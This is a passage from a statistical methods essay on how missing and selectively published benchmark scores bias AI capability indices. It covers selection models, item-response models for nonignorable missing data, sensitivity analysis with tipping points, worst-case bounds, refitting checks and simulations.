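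Howe also fitted the model to real benchmark results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from machine-learning papers. For each task, the table covered the eight datasets that papers reported most often, and both equations used the same predictors, a measure of each method's ability and a term for each dataset. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a well-known indication that the data cannot determine it. The remaining estimates differed in sign. The estimate was 0.87 for one pair of image datasets, which would mean that researchers reported their better results, and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents these fits as a warning and does not use them to estimate selective reporting.

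### How much depends on normal errors

When the selection rule is known, the shape of the errors has a moderate effect. If developers publish the top half of their results, the average error in the published results shifts up by 0.80 standard deviations for normal errors, 0.87 for errors spread evenly over a range, and 0.71 for Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. The differences grow as developers publish a smaller share of their results. For the top 2%, the shifts are 2.42, 1.70 and 2.98, respectively.

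The shape of the error distribution matters far more when the analyst has to estimate ρ without an excluded variable. Under the model, errors follow a bell curve, and withholding poor results gives the visible errors a longer upper tail. Anything else that skews the errors in the same way will also produce a positive estimate of ρ. This happens with benchmark logits near the ceiling, where a couple of extra right answers can move a score from 97% to almost 100% and its logit by several units. Near the floor the skew runs the other way, and the estimate of ρ may be negative, as if developers preferred to publish bad results. Modelling the noise with a beta distribution, as Epoch AI does, would reduce this problem, but the analyst would then have to specify how beta-distributed errors correlate with the publication decision.

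Howe cites a version of the model, built on regression trees, that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. In psychometrics, *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (Bacci and Bartolucci, 2014) replaces normally distributed traits with a small number of classes. Such methods protect against assuming the wrong distribution, but they also remove the assumption that allowed the model to produce an answer without an excluded variable, so a good excluded variable becomes more necessary.

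### A latent tendency to be observed

Educational testers have their own selection model, for students who skip questions. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, used item response theory for both the answers and the gaps. The second part of the model is

logit(probability of an answer) = ξ − β

where ξ (xi) is a student's tendency to answer and β is how readily students skip the question. Ability θ and tendency ξ come from a joint normal distribution, and the fit estimates their correlation. If able students skip less, every gap is itself some evidence of low ability.

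The method also improves estimates of item difficulty. In simulations, Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found that ignoring such gaps significantly increased the estimation errors and that modelling them largely solved the problem. But when the correlation between ability and tendency is small, with a suggested limit of about 0.3, leaving out the missing answers does almost no harm. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, attribute this result to several earlier studies, including Pohl, Graefe and Rose (2014), *Dealing With Omitted and Not-Reached Items in Competence Tests*.

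Those studies had mostly generated their missing answers from the same latent tendency that the model assumes. Pohl and Becker also tested cases where whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. They simulated 3,000 students and 32 questions, with 30% of the answers missing. The table gives the error in average ability, on a scale where students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

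| Which answers were missing | Gaps scored as wrong | Gaps left out | Latent-tendency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Those of students with a low tendency to answer | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers, three times as often as right ones | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Only wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

In the last two rows, the latent-tendency model is barely better than ignoring the gaps. When only wrong answers were missing, it estimated a correlation of −0.92 between ability and the tendency to skip, although the simulation contained no such tendency. A correlation that strong is a warning, but the measures of fit were almost the same as in the second row, where the model was correct, so they couldn't be used to tell which process had produced the gaps. The warning can also be weak. With 10% of answers missing and wrong ones three times as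 likely to be missing, the estimated correlation was only −0.09, while the estimate of average ability was 0.11 too high.

An extension based on work by Mislevy and Wu adds the answer itself to the equation:

logit(probability of an answer) = ξ − β + κx

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If κ (kappa) is zero, this is the latent-tendency model. If κ is very large, students skip only the questions they would have got wrong, so it is correct to score skipped questions as wrong. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) reports a simulation with 1,500 students and 20 questions in which the extended model was nearly unbiased in almost every condition.

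Whether κ can be learned from real data is debatable. Pohl and Becker say that the analyst has to supply it, which makes the model a tool for sensitivity analysis. Robitzsch estimated it in the simulation and for 45 countries in PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. But he simulated the answers from the same model he then fitted, so the model's assumed shape was guaranteed to be correct. With real data, an estimate of κ depends on the model's assumed shape, much as a Heckman estimate of ρ does without an excluded variable.

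In the PISA data, scoring missing answers as wrong fitted better than the latent-tendency model in most countries. Robitzsch also argues, independently of fit, that countries could exploit a lenient treatment of missing answers by encouraging students to skip questions. An AI index has the same problem if a developer can raise its model's estimated ability by withholding a poor score.

### When someone other than the test-taker leaves the gap

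AI models don't decide which benchmarks to take, so the psychometric model needs several changes before it fits a score matrix.

The tendency ξ belongs to whoever controls publication, usually a developer with many models. A table may have 200 models but only a dozen developers with enough of their own reports to study. A correlation estimated from twelve developers has a standard error of about 0.3, which is as large as the correlation below which missing scores hardly matter.

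Adding a tendency for each AI model to a tendency for each benchmark also can't reproduce a table in which old models lack scores on hard benchmarks and new models lack scores on easy ones. If the formula makes a new model more likely to have a score on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, it does the same for an old model. The equation therefore needs the gap between the model's and the benchmark's release dates as a predictor. *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, by Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, extends the tendency model to include covariates, which would allow this.

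The correction may also be unnecessary where it works. If the mask depends only on ability and a latent tendency, analysts can ignore it in a joint fit with free abilities, so the latent-tendency model mainly repairs marginal fits. Withheld scores are closest to the last two rows of the table, where the model fails, because a developer has seen the result, whereas a student who skips a question has only a feeling about the answer.

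If scores are missing because the analyst filtered them out, for instance by keeping only a model's highest score, the analyst can include the discarded results in the score equation without estimating anyone's tendency to run or report scores.

### Separate equations for not run and not published

Testers distinguish questions a student skipped from those the student never reached. Rose, von Davier and Nagengast (2016), in *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models*, show that the two kinds of missing answer have different statistical properties and need different treatment in a joint model. *Evaluation of student proficiency through a multidimensional finite mixture IRT model* (2016) makes a similar distinction for university exams. The analysis can ignore a score that is missing by design because the student was not yet due to take the exam, but whether a student skips an exam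 that is due may depend on ability.

For benchmarks, the equivalent distinction is between evaluations that nobody ran and results that somebody withheld. Suppose evaluators run an expensive benchmark on 40 of 100 models and a cheap one on 80, choosing the models without regard to how they would score. Developers then publish only the better half of the results on each benchmark, which leaves 20 visible scores for the expensive one and 40 for the cheap one. If σ is 0.3, both published averages are 0.24 logits too high.

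An analyst who fits a single selection equation here, with price as the excluded variable, will miss the selection. Twice as many scores are visible on the cheap benchmark as on the expensive one, but after adjusting for difficulty they are no lower. The estimate of ρ will therefore be zero, which suggests no selection, even though developers withheld half of all results. Price affected only the decision to run the benchmark, while the bias came from the decision to publish the score. An excluded variable can be used to detect selection only if it affects the decision that depends on the score.

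The decisions to run a benchmark and to report its score can also affect which scores are missing in opposite ways. A laboratory may skip an old benchmark because trial runs scored near 100%, which removes high scores, while its communications team withholds low ones. A single ρ would average the two effects and could be near zero.

### Candidate variables

In an ability fit, an excluded variable has to vary across model-benchmark pairs. A benchmark's price doesn't help much, because the benchmark's free difficulty parameter absorbs any shift shared by all models. Likewise, a model's ability parameter absorbs anything constant across its benchmarks.

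| Variable | Decision it affects | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running this model on this benchmark | Running | Evaluators may save money with smaller token budgets or fewer attempts, which lowers the score |
| Whether the model had a programming interface when the benchmark came out | Running | A provider may delay or restrict access because the model is unusually good at the task, such as hacking |
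| Whether an independent leaderboard was active when the model came out | Running and publishing | The leaderboard may use a different setup from the developer |
| Whether the benchmark came out before the model | Mainly running | The model may have trained on the questions |
| Page limit of the paper reporting the result | Publishing | Different kinds of work may go to venues with different limits, and company reports usually have none |

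Howe suggests the last two as candidates for the Papers with Code data, but didn't test them.

Price has a further weakness because the cost of a run depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a model may score higher because it reasons for longer. The price per token is safer to use than the total cost because it is set before the run. But a model's price per token is the same on every benchmark, so it has to be combined with the typical length of each benchmark's tasks. An interface can also provide a different version of a model from the one in the company's app, in which case availability affects which version is tested.

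The dates when an independent leaderboard was running look like the most promising way to detect selective publication. While the leaderboard tests every new model and publishes every result, its scores have no publication bias. After it closes, newer models have only their developers' own figures. If these models start to beat their predicted scores on that benchmark but not on others, the cause could be selective publication, or it could be a better prompt or a larger computing budget in the developers' runs. To tell which, evaluators would have to rerun a few of the later models under the old setup. Leaderboards also tend to close when a benchmark saturates, and scores near the maximum leave little room for a difference to show.

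Analysts can partly test a candidate variable on a table without gaps, such as the WILD dataset. If the price of a run predicts how far a score in that table lies from the fitted curve, price affects the scores themselves and doesn't qualify. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because evaluators who produced a complete dataset used one setup and had no reason to economise on particular runs.

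### Existing indices and a minimal model

No published AI capability index appears to have fitted a selection model of this kind. Howe's fits to Papers with Code come closest, but they don't produce an index. Both versions of the Epoch scale fit the observed scores without modelling which scores are missing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) places 354 model configurations on a common scale using 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, and takes those scores as given in all its analyses. It weights the benchmarks for each model according to which ones have reported scores for that model, so that several near-copies of one test don't count as separate evidence. This weighting can't recover a poor result that a developer left out.

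*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, also estimates ability from observed scores. It fits logits with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so its score equation could serve as the first half of a selection model. Evaluation price would be an awkward excluded variable because the index keeps price information out of its ability estimates in order to compare price with quality, and a selection equation containing prices would let that information in.

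A minimal model for a score matrix would have three equations:

y = a(θ − b) + ε

someone runs the benchmark if r + u > 0, where r = c₀ + c₁·(date gap) + c₂·(interface available) + c₃·(expected cost)

the developer publishes the result if q + v > 0, where q = g₀ + g₁·(publication rule) + (developer's tendency)

The publication rule stands for whatever excluded variable the analyst can defend, such as a promise to report a fixed list. In the simplest version, only v correlates with ε, with correlation ρ. Scores from independent evaluators that publish everything have a publication probability of 1, so each contributes Φ(r) times the normal density of the score to the likelihood. A developer's score contributes the same product times Φ((q + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²)). An empty cell that only the developer could have filled contributes 1 − Φ(r)Φ(q).

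The model is hard to fit because, as the last expression shows, an empty cell gives information only about the product of the two probabilities. A benchmark that developers rarely run therefore looks the same as one they often run but seldom report. The model has to separate these cases using independent scores, records of which evaluations took place, and the excluded variables. Where those are weak, it is better to refit the ability trend with ρ fixed at several values, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.6, than to report a single estimate.

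Before using the model on real gaps, an analyst should try it in the masking test on WILD described earlier, but also remove some poor results by a known rule. The fit should recover the difficulties estimated from the full table, and it should return a ρ near zero when results are instead removed without regard to score. The trial is worth repeating without the excluded variable, because Howe's results suggest that the intervals may still look acceptable when the estimates are wrong.

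## Testing how far the conclusions depend on unseen scores

No fit, imputation or selection model can determine the unseen scores from the table alone. But an analyst can work out how much those scores would have to shift for a conclusion to fail, and judge whether a shift of that size is believable. The steps are to state the conclusion, shift the unseen scores until it fails, calculate the worst case, refit without parts of the table, and test the whole procedure on simulated data with a known trend.

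### Stating the conclusion first

The test should start by naming the conclusion to be tested, such as a ranking, a rate of progress or the date at which models cross a threshold. Conclusions drawn from the same scale can differ greatly in how much they depend on a few scores.

*The Price of Intelligence* linked older and newer models on its scale through ten benchmarks, each with at least ten scores on either side of July 2024. A test flagged six that behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had been trained on the questions. Removing the six left the order of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The average ability of the models on sale still rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in a year and a half. But the price of a given level of ability was estimated to fall by 32% a year instead of 59%, because the price calculation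 depends on the distances between models.

Those two figures treat the ability estimates as exact. The paper's preregistered method allows for errors in those estimates, and with it the slowdown was smaller and could have been due to chance.

In the example of Old, Middle and New, suppose Old and New came out four years apart and the conclusion being tested is that ability rose by more than 0.7 units a year. The estimate is 1 unit a year.

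### Shifting the unseen scores by δ

The basic test fills empty cells with predicted scores, lowers the suspect ones by an amount δ and fits the scale again. The shift should be in logits, because the same percentage cut moves a high score much further along the scale than a low one. Cutting a score of 1.8% by a tenth lowers it by 0.1 logits, while cutting 98.2% by a tenth lowers it by 2.

Statisticians call this a pattern-mixture model. A selection model describes how a score affects its chance of being seen. A pattern-mixture model instead describes how scores differ between filled and empty cells. *Change of d-irection*, a paper on combining psychological studies, gives the formula behind it:

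P(scores, mask) = P(scores | mask) × P(mask)

The simplest assumption about the first factor is that unseen scores lie δ below their predictions. Leurent, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, prefer this approach for medical trials because people find a difference in scores easier to interpret than a change in the odds that a score is observed.

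In the example, the fit predicts 1.8% for Old on Hard and 98.2% for New on Easy. The analyst fills both cells with these predictions, lowers only Old's filled-in score by δ logits, and fits all six scores by least squares on logits, with equal weights and slopes of 1. Old's logits are now 0 and −4 − δ, which average −2 − δ/2. New's still average 2, so the ability gap is 4 + δ/2. The three logits on Easy average 2 and those on Hard average −2 − δ/3, so the difficulty gap is 4 + δ/3.

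| δ | Assumed score of Old on Hard | Ability gap | Difficulty gap | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 4.7% | 3.5 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.5 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5.0 | 4.67 | 1.25 |

A negative δ means Old would have done better than predicted. Moving from δ = 0 to δ = 1 removes about one right answer in a hundred but adds half a unit to the ability gap. The whole increase is between Old and Middle, so if the three models were equally spaced at δ = 0, progress that looked steady now appears to slow.

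The result also depends on which cells the analyst fills. If only Old's cell gets an assumed score and New's stays empty, the ability gap becomes 4 + 0.75δ. When New's cell is filled too, its score repeats the original estimate, which keeps the scale from shifting.

Filling every empty cell dilutes the effect of withheld scores, especially in a sparse table. Suppose a model has seven published scores and three withheld ones that lie 0.8 logits below their predictions, and all slopes are 1. Filling just those three cells lowers its ability by 3/10 of 0.8, or 0.24 units, which is about five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Also filling all the other empty cells of a 38-benchmark table with predictions from the first fit would reduce the change to 0.06 units. It's therefore better to fill only the suspect cells, such as a benchmark on which a developer reported its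 previous model but not the current one.

With multiple imputation, the analyst lowers the suspect scores by the same δ in every completed table, so the interval still includes the uncertainty in the predictions.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

If the analyst also lowers New's score on Easy by δ, both gaps return to 4. Only the difference between the two shifts affects the estimated progress.

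Leurent and colleagues found much the same in a trial of a weight-loss programme, where only 31% of the 537 participants had complete data. Under MAR, the programme had a 48% chance of being cost-effective. Lowering the missing quality-of-life scores by 10% in both groups reduced this only to 41%. Lowering them only in the treated group reduced it to 4%, while lowering them only in the control group raised it to 93%.

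An ability trend compares old models with new ones, so the analyst needs one δ for old models on new benchmarks and another for new models on old benchmarks, and has to try a grid of combinations of the two. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* tried 25 combinations of shifts to missing IQ scores at ages 8 and 15. The estimated link between gender and IQ at 15 hardly changed with the age-8 shift, but the largest value of the age-15 shift almost halved it. A grid like this shows which assumption affects the result most and so deserves the most attention.

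The shift δ can also depend on why a score is missing. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* varies δ for missing HIV tests in a health survey according to what people had reported about their own status. For AI models, δ could be zero where a provider withdrew the model before anyone could test it, and positive where the developer probably has a result but hasn't published it.

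The HIV paper also mentions giving δ a probability distribution, which produces a single answer. Some of the specialists Leurent and colleagues consulted found this less informative than separate scenarios. For a disputed forecast they are probably right, because readers who disagree about δ can look up the result for their own value in a table of scenarios.

### The tipping point and its plausibility

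The tipping point, written δ*, is the shift at which the conclusion changes. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, demonstrates it on a simulated register of 8,000 patients. A treatment seemed to improve a health score by 1.2 points, but the estimated benefit fell to zero if missing treated patients were 7.2 points worse than predicted and the shift for missing untreated patients was a third as large. At a shift of only 4.7 points, the 95% interval already included zero, so the result was no longer statistically significant. Eriksson also reviewed 61 registry studies and found that none reported a tipping point.

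The example also has two tipping points. A rate of 0.7 units a year means an ability gap of 2.8. With both cells filled, the estimate reaches this gap at δ = −2.4, where Old would have scored 16.8% on Hard. To find the second tipping point, the analyst can keep the original standard error of 0.52, an approximation that Leurent and colleagues also suggest exploring. The lower end of the 95% interval then reaches 2.8 at δ = −0.36, where Old would have scored 2.6%. If only Old's cell is filled, the scores at the two tipping points are 8.3% and 2.3%.

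The selection model gives a rough idea of whether withheld results could produce shifts of that size. If developers publish their best results and withhold the rest, and the predictions share the published scores' upward bias, withheld scores lie 1.6 to 2 standard deviations below their predictions, for any published share from 10% to 90%. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates the standard deviation of scores around its fitted curves at 0.449 logits, which makes δ about 0.7 to 0.9. Part of that scatter comes from differences in test setups, and real selection is less strict, so 0.9 is a fairly cautious upper value for shifts due to withheld results.

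A positive δ for Old makes progress look faster, so it can't overturn the claim that progress exceeded 0.7 units a year. The claim is at risk if Old would have scored higher than predicted, which can happen when real scores flatten out near the floor. In the earlier example, a few very easy questions on Hard gave Old a score of 2.8%. That is past the second tipping point but well short of the first, so the data no longer establish a rate above 0.7, although the best estimate is still above it.

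Evaluators can also estimate δ by running a random sample of the empty cells. If 30 new results scatter around their predictions by 0.45 logits, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.08. The scatter is larger near the floor. Withdrawn models can't be run, so for their cells Leurent and colleagues recommend agreeing on a plausible range for δ with people who know why the data are missing, ideally before anyone sees the results.

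### Worst-case bounds

Instead of choosing a δ, one can compute bounds by letting every unseen score take any possible value, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed from the late 1980s. On Hard, Middle scored 11.9% and New scored 50%. The average for Hard would be 20.6% if Old had scored 0%, and 54.0% if Old had scored 100%. The same calculation for Easy gives a range of 46.0% to 79.4%. The two ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the observed scores do not even establish that Hard is harder than Easy.

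The difficulty of Hard has no finite bound in logits, because scores of 0% and 100% have infinite logits. Any bound comes from the rule the analyst uses to replace those scores.

Even bounds on average scores are too wide to be useful in real tables, because their width equals the share of scores that are missing. The average benchmark in Ho and colleagues' table has scores for 35 of 179 models, so the bounds on its average score are 80 percentage points apart.

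The bounds narrow considerably if we make the weak assumption that Old would have scored no higher than Middle on Hard, and New no lower than Middle on Easy. The average score is then between 20.6% and 24.6% on Hard and between 75.4% and 79.4% on Easy, so Hard is clearly harder. On the logit scale, the equal-weight fit gives an ability gap of at least 2 units, or 0.5 units a year, but still no upper limit. This supports a claim of substantial progress, but not the claim of 0.7 units a year.

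The assumption itself can fail for models with unusual strengths. An older coding model might beat a newer general one on a coding benchmark.

### Refitting without parts of the table

Another kind of test removes scores that are present. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, their estimate of the typical rate of progress hardly changed. Their estimates also usually changed very little when they used a different benchmark to fix the scale's origin and unit.

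Neither check tests the effect of date-ordered gaps. Removing benchmarks at random leaves the same two corners of the table empty. If those corners make the estimated rate 15% too low, they do so in every refit, so the spread of the results doesn't reveal the error. Random removal also rarely breaks a particular link. If each refit drops 8 of the 38 benchmarks, the chance of dropping three specific ones is about 1 in 150. Changing the anchor reveals even less, because in a fit without a penalty it only changes the origin and unit of the scale.

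Deliberately changing the data can affect the result more than removing scores at random. Including the scores from before 2023 put the rate just below the 95% range from random removal.

An analyst should therefore remove the important links on purpose, refitting each time without:

- one linking model
- one linking benchmark, and then all the suspect ones together
- the scores that one developer reported
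- the models released in one half-year

Removing suspect benchmarks together matters because two of them may share a flaw, such as leaked questions, and dropping only one would leave the other distorting the scale in the same way. Developers' own scores deserve attention because they are often concentrated on the benchmarks that link the scale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, they make up 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks and 19% of those on the rest.

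Suppose ten models like Middle link Easy to Hard, and each gives an estimate of the difficulty gap with a standard error of 0.44. Removing one of them should typically shift the combined estimate by about 0.05 units, so a shift well above 0.1 suggests that the model is unusual or its scores are wrong. If a removal splits the table into two parts, the analyst should report that the trend depends on that one link.

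The shape of the curve also needs testing. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. The curves differ mostly near the floor and ceiling, where many of the missing scores would lie. The straight line gives exactly 0% to every model far enough below a benchmark, while the S-curve still gives those models different scores. Since accuracy on observed scores can't show which curve is better, the trend should be estimated with both.

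### A refit with four abilities

All the refits described so far give each model a single ability. In 2026, a Bayesian refit of the Epoch index used four abilities: abstract puzzles, science, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It also included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale couldn't fit them, because most people score almost perfectly on some visual puzzles that many models fail, and close to chance on graduate science questions that models answer well.

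The table was only 6% full, and the scores alone did not determine the four abilities. Repeated runs of the fitting program produced two different sets of abilities. The team got one consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the previous one, by more if more time has passed.

Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups differently. In the six, the best models are on course to pass committees of experts on agent tasks by mid-2027, while in the four they will soon have passed every human group. On abstract puzzles, though, the four runs place the best models lower than the six do, below the average person rather than above.

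The date-ordered gaps are clearest in the ability measured by older question-answering tests. Evaluators last ran the eight benchmarks most characteristic of this ability on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the estimates for current models came from the added assumptions. The team left this ability out of its forecasts.

The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that models differ in more than one way. But the left-out scores all came from cells that someone had chosen to fill, so the test doesn't show how well the model predicts scores that were never collected. The assumption of steady improvement within families also builds some progress into the estimates, especially for recent models with few scores. Anyone extrapolating a trend from these estimates should refit the model with half and double the assumed improvement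 to see how much the trend changes.

Ho and colleagues' results on random subsets of benchmarks suggest that the rate of progress on one scale is stable. Here, forecasts of when models would overtake people differed by months or years between equally good fits. A rate that stays stable when benchmarks are removed does not guarantee a stable crossing date.

### Simulating with the real mask

A simulation can measure the error that the gaps cause, because the analyst knows the true trend:

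1. Take the fitted abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels as the truth, and calculate the trend they imply.
2. Generate a score with random noise for every cell of the table, including the empty ones.
3. Delete exactly the scores that are missing from the real table.
4. Apply the usual filters, refit the scale and estimate the trend.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The average difference from the true trend is the bias, and the spread of the estimates shows the random error.

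A second version adds selective reporting. The analyst draws the noise in developers' own scores only from the upper half of its distribution, as if developers had published only the results that beat expectations. The analyst keeps the mask from the real data, so any additional bias comes from the selective reporting.

The earlier calculation with a penalty is a noise-free case of the first version. It gave an ability gap of 3.05 instead of 4. A simulation would reveal this kind of shrinkage even when the predicted scores look good.

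Earlier simulations don't provide this figure for an ability trend. The masks in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* don't resemble the gaps in a table ordered by date, and Ho and colleagues used random gaps in their acceleration tests. Kang did make the gaps depend on difficulty, and the item response fit kept a rank correlation of at least 0.993 with the true order in all 150 conditions. But rank correlations don't show whether the scale has shrunk. If every distance came out a quarter too short, the ranking would still be perfect, but the estimated rate of progress would be 25% too low. Kang's fit also assumes that abilities come from a standard normal distribution, which pulls the estimates together slightly, although the hundreds of simulated trials per cell would have kept this effect small.

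The simulation treats the fitted values as true, so if the original fit smoothed out a real acceleration, the simulated data won't contain it. It helps to repeat the simulation with a faster trend, a slower one and a sudden bend, and with scores that flatten out near the floor. If the error is about the same each time, the analyst can correct for it with some confidence; otherwise, the published interval should cover the range of errors.

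### What a published trend should disclose

Eriksson's minimum reporting set for patient registries includes the range of δ tested and the tipping point. *The Price of Intelligence* recommends publishing results under several treatments of error and checking the distances on a scale as well as the rankings. For an ability trend, readers need:

- **The mask:** which cells have scores, with the release dates of models and benchmarks and the source of every score.
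- **The filters:** each rule for excluding models, benchmarks or scores, and the trend without it.
- **The linking scores:** which models and benchmarks connect each period to the next, and how the trend changes without them.
- **The δ range:** the shifts tested for old and new models, the reasons for choosing them, and the tipping points for both the estimate and its interval.
- **The simulation error:** the bias and spread under the real mask, with and without selective reporting.

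The resulting statement for the three models could read as follows. Ability rose by 4 units in four years (95% interval 3.0 to 5.0), based on four of six possible scores and one linking model. If both missing scores were filled in, the best estimate would stay above 0.7 units a year unless Old would have scored about 17% or more on Hard. However, if Old would have scored 2.6%, the interval would no longer exclude 0.7. If Middle's result on Hard had become public only because it beat expectations, and such results vary by 0.5 logits, the method would on average understate the gap by 0.4 units.
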